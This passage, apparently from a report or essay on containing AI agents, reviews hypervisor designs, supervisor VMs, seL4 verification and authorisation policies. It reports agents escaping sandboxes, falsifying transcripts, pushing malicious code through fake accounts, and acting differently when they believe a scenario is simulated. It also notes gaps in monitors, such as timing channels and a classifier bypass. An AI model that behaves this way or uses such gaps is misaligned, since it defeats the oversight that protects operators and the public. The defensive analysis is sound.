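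However, O'Rahilly told WIRED that other experiments suggest Claude behaves more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real. The incidents in Anthropic's cyber evaluations are consistent with this, since Mythos 5 justified its attacks by saying that everything was simulated. A model might plausibly stay inside the sandbox when it suspects that someone is measuring its conduct, and take more risks when it thinks that nothing it can reach is real.

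Anthropic and the UK's AISI have had a related disagreement about AISI's July test, and published separate assessments of it in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines Mythos 5's conduct in the nine runs that went out of bounds. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

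Researchers could settle more of this by running each scenario several times and changing only what the model believes about it, as peralice did with a single sentence. If the rate of misaligned use stayed the same whether the model thought it was in a test, a harmless simulation or a customer's system, the developer would have much better reason to expect the same behavior after release.

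## Proposals for stronger isolation and the dispute over whether it is enough

As long as developers can't predict how a model will behave outside a test, they have reason to want a barrier that holds whatever the model does. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor for models that may be actively malicious and may study their own sandbox to find a way out. The hypervisor confines the model's own computation, while the sandboxes around today's coding agents confine only the agents' commands.

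### Separate processors for the model and its hypervisor

An ordinary hypervisor shares processor cores with its virtual machines, which makes attacks like Spectre possible. Guillotine gives the hypervisor its own cores, and the model's cores run only the model once the machine has started. This removes the side channels that come from sharing a core, although a model could presumably still measure how long the hypervisor takes to answer a request.

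Guillotine separates memory in the same way. An ordinary hypervisor shares memory chips with its virtual machines and keeps tables of which parts each one may use, so an error in the tables can expose the hypervisor. In Guillotine, no wire connects the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory, but the hypervisor can pause a model core, read or change the model's memory, and then let the model continue one instruction at a time.

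The hypervisor can also lock the model's memory so that nothing can add or change executable code, which is meant to stop the model from rewriting itself into a more capable one. This resembles the older rule that memory may be writable or executable but not both. It has the same gap, since a Python interpreter already loaded in memory could still run new programs.

Some virtual machines get direct access to a network card or graphics processor to run faster. Guillotine forbids this. The model writes each request into a shared area of memory and signals a hypervisor core, which examines the request, contacts the device and returns the result. A limit on signals keeps the model from overloading the hypervisor. This arrangement could slow large models considerably, because they do most of their computing on graphics processors, but Mickens and colleagues report no measurements.

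Guillotine's hypervisor lets a misbehaviour detector observe the model very closely and gives it strong controls over the model, but the detector still has to determine which requests are harmful. The detector is a trusted component, and the design does not specify how it works.

Guillotine systems also identify themselves when they connect to other computers and refuse connections from each other, so that models can't collaborate on improving themselves. This safeguard would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July, because they communicated through a shared service instead of connecting directly.

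### Six levels of isolation

An operator normally stops a virtual machine with a software command, which may fail if the code inside has taken over the hypervisor. Guillotine adds physical ways to stop the model.

| Level | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Standard | It uses its approved connections under supervision |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts its inputs or outputs, or records more of them |
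| Severed | It loses all connections but keeps its power, so that investigators can examine it |
| Offline | The machine powers down, and switches physically disconnect its cables |
| Decapitation | The switches damage the cables, so that someone has to replace them |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the installation |

The hypervisor can raise the level by itself but can't lower it. It and a control console exchange signals regularly, and if either stops receiving the other's signals, the system goes offline.

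Seven administrators run the console. Five must agree to loosen the restrictions, but only three to tighten them. A model would therefore have to persuade five administrators to gain more freedom. It would also need five to block tighter restrictions, since any three others could impose them. As described, however, three votes would also be enough to burn down a data centre. The voting rule also helps only if the administrators recognise the danger. On June 27, OpenAI's responders knew what the agents were doing and still let the run continue.

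Mickens and colleagues want the law to require such a hypervisor for models that pose systemic risks, and to reduce the legal liability of companies that comply. Inspectors would visit in person to check that nobody had tampered with the hardware or added to it, because a model might persuade a technician to do either.

### A working prototype with a separate supervisor

No one appears to have built Guillotine, which would need new processors. The closest working system is *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a prototype from Imperial College London and Microsoft, published in November in response to that year's incidents. It puts the agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another. The supervisor holds the passwords, checks every file and network request against the user's rules, and keeps the log.

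Airlock uses Arm's version of confidential computing, with modified firmware, to isolate the two virtual machines from each other and from the host. This isolation is designed to hold even if the host's operating system and hypervisor are both helping the agent. The agent's virtual machine has one connection for files and one for network messages, and both lead to the supervisor, so an agent that took over its entire virtual machine would still be subject to the same rules.

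In July, agents falsified their own transcripts. Airlock's log would be harder to falsify because the agent can't reach it, and an outside ledger reveals later changes to the log even if the supervisor is compromised. But the log covers only the requests that the supervisor handles, so it isn't a full record of what the agent computed.

Airlock's extra protection slowed file access and short network messages by less than 15%, but cut network throughput by 51 to 70%. Abdollahi and colleagues think this matters little for typical agent tasks. They ran the tests on a small development board that approximates the required processor, so commercial hardware may perform differently. Airlock also leaves some timing and covert channels open, and its designers say it does not cover misuse of services the agent is allowed to use.

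### What the proof of seL4 covers

Both designs fail if the trusted software has a flaw. One way to make a flaw less likely is to have that software do very little. A column in ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, recommends Linux's strictest filter, partly because the kernel's code for such a simple rule is probably correct. The filter permits little beyond reading and writing, which is enough for compression or encryption but not for a coding agent.

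Mickens and colleagues want Guillotine's hypervisor to be formally verified, meaning mathematically proven to meet its specification. They cite seL4, a small kernel that can also act as a hypervisor. Zhang et al. (2026) report in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code and about 600 lines of assembly code, with roughly 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 for each line of C.

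The proof connects several descriptions of the same kernel. The most abstract one specifies what each system call should do, a more detailed one specifies how, and the last is the C code itself. The main theorem states that the code never does anything the specification rules out:

behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours the specification allows.

If the specification lets a process write to a region of memory only when it holds a permission, then no input can make the code write there without one. Testing can't establish this, because nobody can try every input. Other proofs show that the specification itself enforces access control.

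seL4's proofs assume that the processor behaves as its manual says and that some low-level code for starting the machine and managing its caches is correct. If devices such as network cards can write to memory on their own, the operator must either trust them or restrain them with other hardware. The proofs apply only to particular processors and settings, and they don't cover timing channels, so a verified kernel could still leak data on a processor with the Spectre flaw. The operator also chooses each program's permissions, and seL4 enforces that choice even if it is careless.

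A more basic limit is that seL4 is small because it leaves most of an operating system's work, including file storage, network software and most drivers, to other programs. If OpenAI's containers had run on seL4, the kernel would still have delivered the agents' requests to the package service, because the agents had permission to send them, and the flaws in the service would still have been exploitable. The service also had permission to use the internet, so confining it to its permissions would not have helped.

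### Proofs written with AI

The obvious remedy is to verify the services too. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), the original seL4 project took about 20 person-years for around 10,000 lines of C. At that rate, verifying a million-line service would take about 2,000 person-years.

AI is reducing the cost of verification. In earlier work, models such as GPT-4o proved only 38% of the theorems they attempted from a verified file system. In 2026, several groups applied language models to the proofs of seL4 itself. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directed a fleet of AI agents on evenings and weekends. Within weeks, they produced a machine-checked proof of a theorem from 1990 and sent a chip design for manufacture. The paper concludes that, at the speed AI works, verification pays for itself.

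Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a small, well-tested program checks every step. But people still have to make sure the theorem is the one they need. A proof that a package service returns only valid packages would be correct but nearly useless, since an agent can hide a message in a valid package. A useful theorem would have to limit how one agent's uploads can affect what another receives, a property close to Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* makes a similar distinction between the effort of producing proofs, which AI has changed, and the effort of trusting them, which AI alone has not.

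Small verified services are therefore much more realistic than in 2009, when seL4's designers finished their proof. A research environment with hundreds of tools is harder to verify, because each tool needs its own specification, which has to change whenever the tool does.

### Bad engineering or capable agents

By autumn 2026, people disagreed about what to learn from the events at OpenAI and Anthropic, even when they agreed on what had happened. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who says he tries hard not to work on AI, reviewed the arguments in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* and has sympathy for both sides.

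Many security specialists think the laboratories did ordinary engineering badly. Willison quotes one of them, Thomas Ptacek, who believes that even a freely available model from 2025, with suitable tools, could have escaped in the same way and then attacked most networks. He thinks this surprises only people who assumed OpenAI had sounder sandboxes. The blog post *ai safety vs security* cites Anthropic's statement that it is now setting its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, which suggests that it had not taken this standard precaution before.

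Green mostly agrees with this criticism. He notes that OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July without installing an available fix for a known flaw in Linux. He also thinks the company had no security team with clear authority over research, because its security chief was responsible for products while the failures occurred in training and evaluation. He argues that nobody can tell how much of the problem lies in the models until the laboratories contain their agents competently.

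*SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for Macs, reports that most people who use coding agents run no sandbox, though it calls its evidence anecdotal.

The alignment camp replies that no sandbox will hold a sufficiently capable agent, so developers also have to make sure it won't try to escape. Security researchers lend this view some support. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) relays their warning that an ordinary virtual machine contains too much exploitable software to hold an agent skilled at hacking. Green also quotes an anonymous engineer on OpenAI's agent security team, who says that thousands of researchers there build and modify training environments, and that any change can undermine the assumptions that made an environment secure.

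This camp claims that agents will find flaws faster than people can repair them, which doesn't depend on the 2021 undecidability argument. Whether that happens depends on who searches first. A developer has its strongest model before anyone else does and can use it to attack its own sandbox before starting a run, as OpenAI now does. Each repair leaves fewer flaws to find in a small sandbox that seldom changes, but in one with hundreds of tools that change every week, new flaws may appear as fast as developers fix the old ones. The speed argument is therefore fairly weak for a system like seL4 and strong for a typical research environment.

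### When the agent needs a connection

The two camps have little to dispute when an agent can work offline. An agent that has to use an outside service, for example to move its user's reservation, is a better test of whether isolation is enough.

A stronger barrier doesn't help much here. Guillotine would pass the request through a supervised port, but its detector would still have to determine whether the request was legitimate. Airlock would guarantee only that the service was on the user's list. Green compares such a sandbox to a prison with perfect walls and an open front gate. Isolation ensures that all traffic goes through the permitted channel, but someone still has to inspect that traffic.

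The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that publishes guidance on securing agents, describes an agent whose permissions specified which reservation service it could call but not whose reservations it could change. CoSAI says a sandbox controls whether an agent can reach a resource, and a separate authorisation system has to control what the agent may do there. It recommends tying every action to a particular person, resource and condition, and having agents that delegate work pass on fewer permissions than they have. These rules would protect a stranger's reservation from both malicious and confused agents.

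Some early results are encouraging. Rashidi describes one system that checks every tool call against a policy before the call runs. In its designers' own tests, a strict policy cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero. Another system withdraws each permission as soon as the agent finishes the part of the task that required it. However, every such mechanism in Rashidi's survey depends on the policy being correct.

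Some harmful actions also break no rule that software can check. In the UK institute's test, the agent asked a maintainer to accept a contribution to an open-source project, a routine request that required only permission to propose code. Someone had to judge the code and the invented supporters to see what was wrong. An agent with better conduct would not have made the attempt.

Where a barrier applies, it is more dependable than a model's good conduct. Even the newest Claude models misused what they found outside the sandbox in about 1% of O'Rahilly and Kaviani's tempting scenarios. But conduct also affects how well the barrier works. If a barrier stops 99% of attempts, an agent that tries once has a 1% chance of getting through, while one that makes a hundred independent attempts has about a 63% chance. OpenAI had trained its July prototype to be persistent, so the sandbox was weaker against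 it than it would have been against an equally skilled model that reported the problem and stopped.

### Models as guards

Agents produce far more traffic than people can read, so other models have to inspect most of it. Green concludes that a sandbox guarded this way is "just another version of the alignment problem", because the operator has to trust the inspecting model, which will usually be cheaper and less capable than the agent it monitors.

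This overstates the difficulty somewhat. A guard needs no tools, no network connection and no goal beyond flagging suspicious requests, so it has less opportunity to do harm than the agent. It can also come from a different developer. But guards make mistakes. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code that, he says, got harmful code past the auto mode classifier 80% of the time. Willison recounts that in a few runs Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked its command to do so. Rehberger recommends a sandbox with restricted network access for agents that work unattended, and Willison agrees.

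### Obedient agents

Green's main worry, which differs from those of both camps, is that agents will follow whoever manages to put text in front of them. He bases this on OpenAI's records, in which one agent called the attack on Hugging Face "clearly unethical" but reversed its position after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A worm could exploit this with a message that makes an agent carry out a harmful task and then forward the message to other agents. OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will pass on such messages, although Green knew of no case outside a laboratory when he wrote.

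A worm could spread through a chain of agents even if every agent stayed inside its sandbox and used only the email and shared documents it was supposed to use. Meta's personal assistant, Muse, runs in a container, keeps passwords away from the model and uses separate software to approve its actions. Green praises the design but still expects a worm to hit Muse eventually, because the hard part is deciding which requests to permit. He compares this to the long struggle against spam.

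The comparison is fair, but email providers also limit how many messages an account can send, which works even when the filter misses the spam. Operators could similarly limit how many new people or agents an assistant may contact in a day. This would slow a worm's spread and give staff more time to notice it, without requiring software to judge what a message means.
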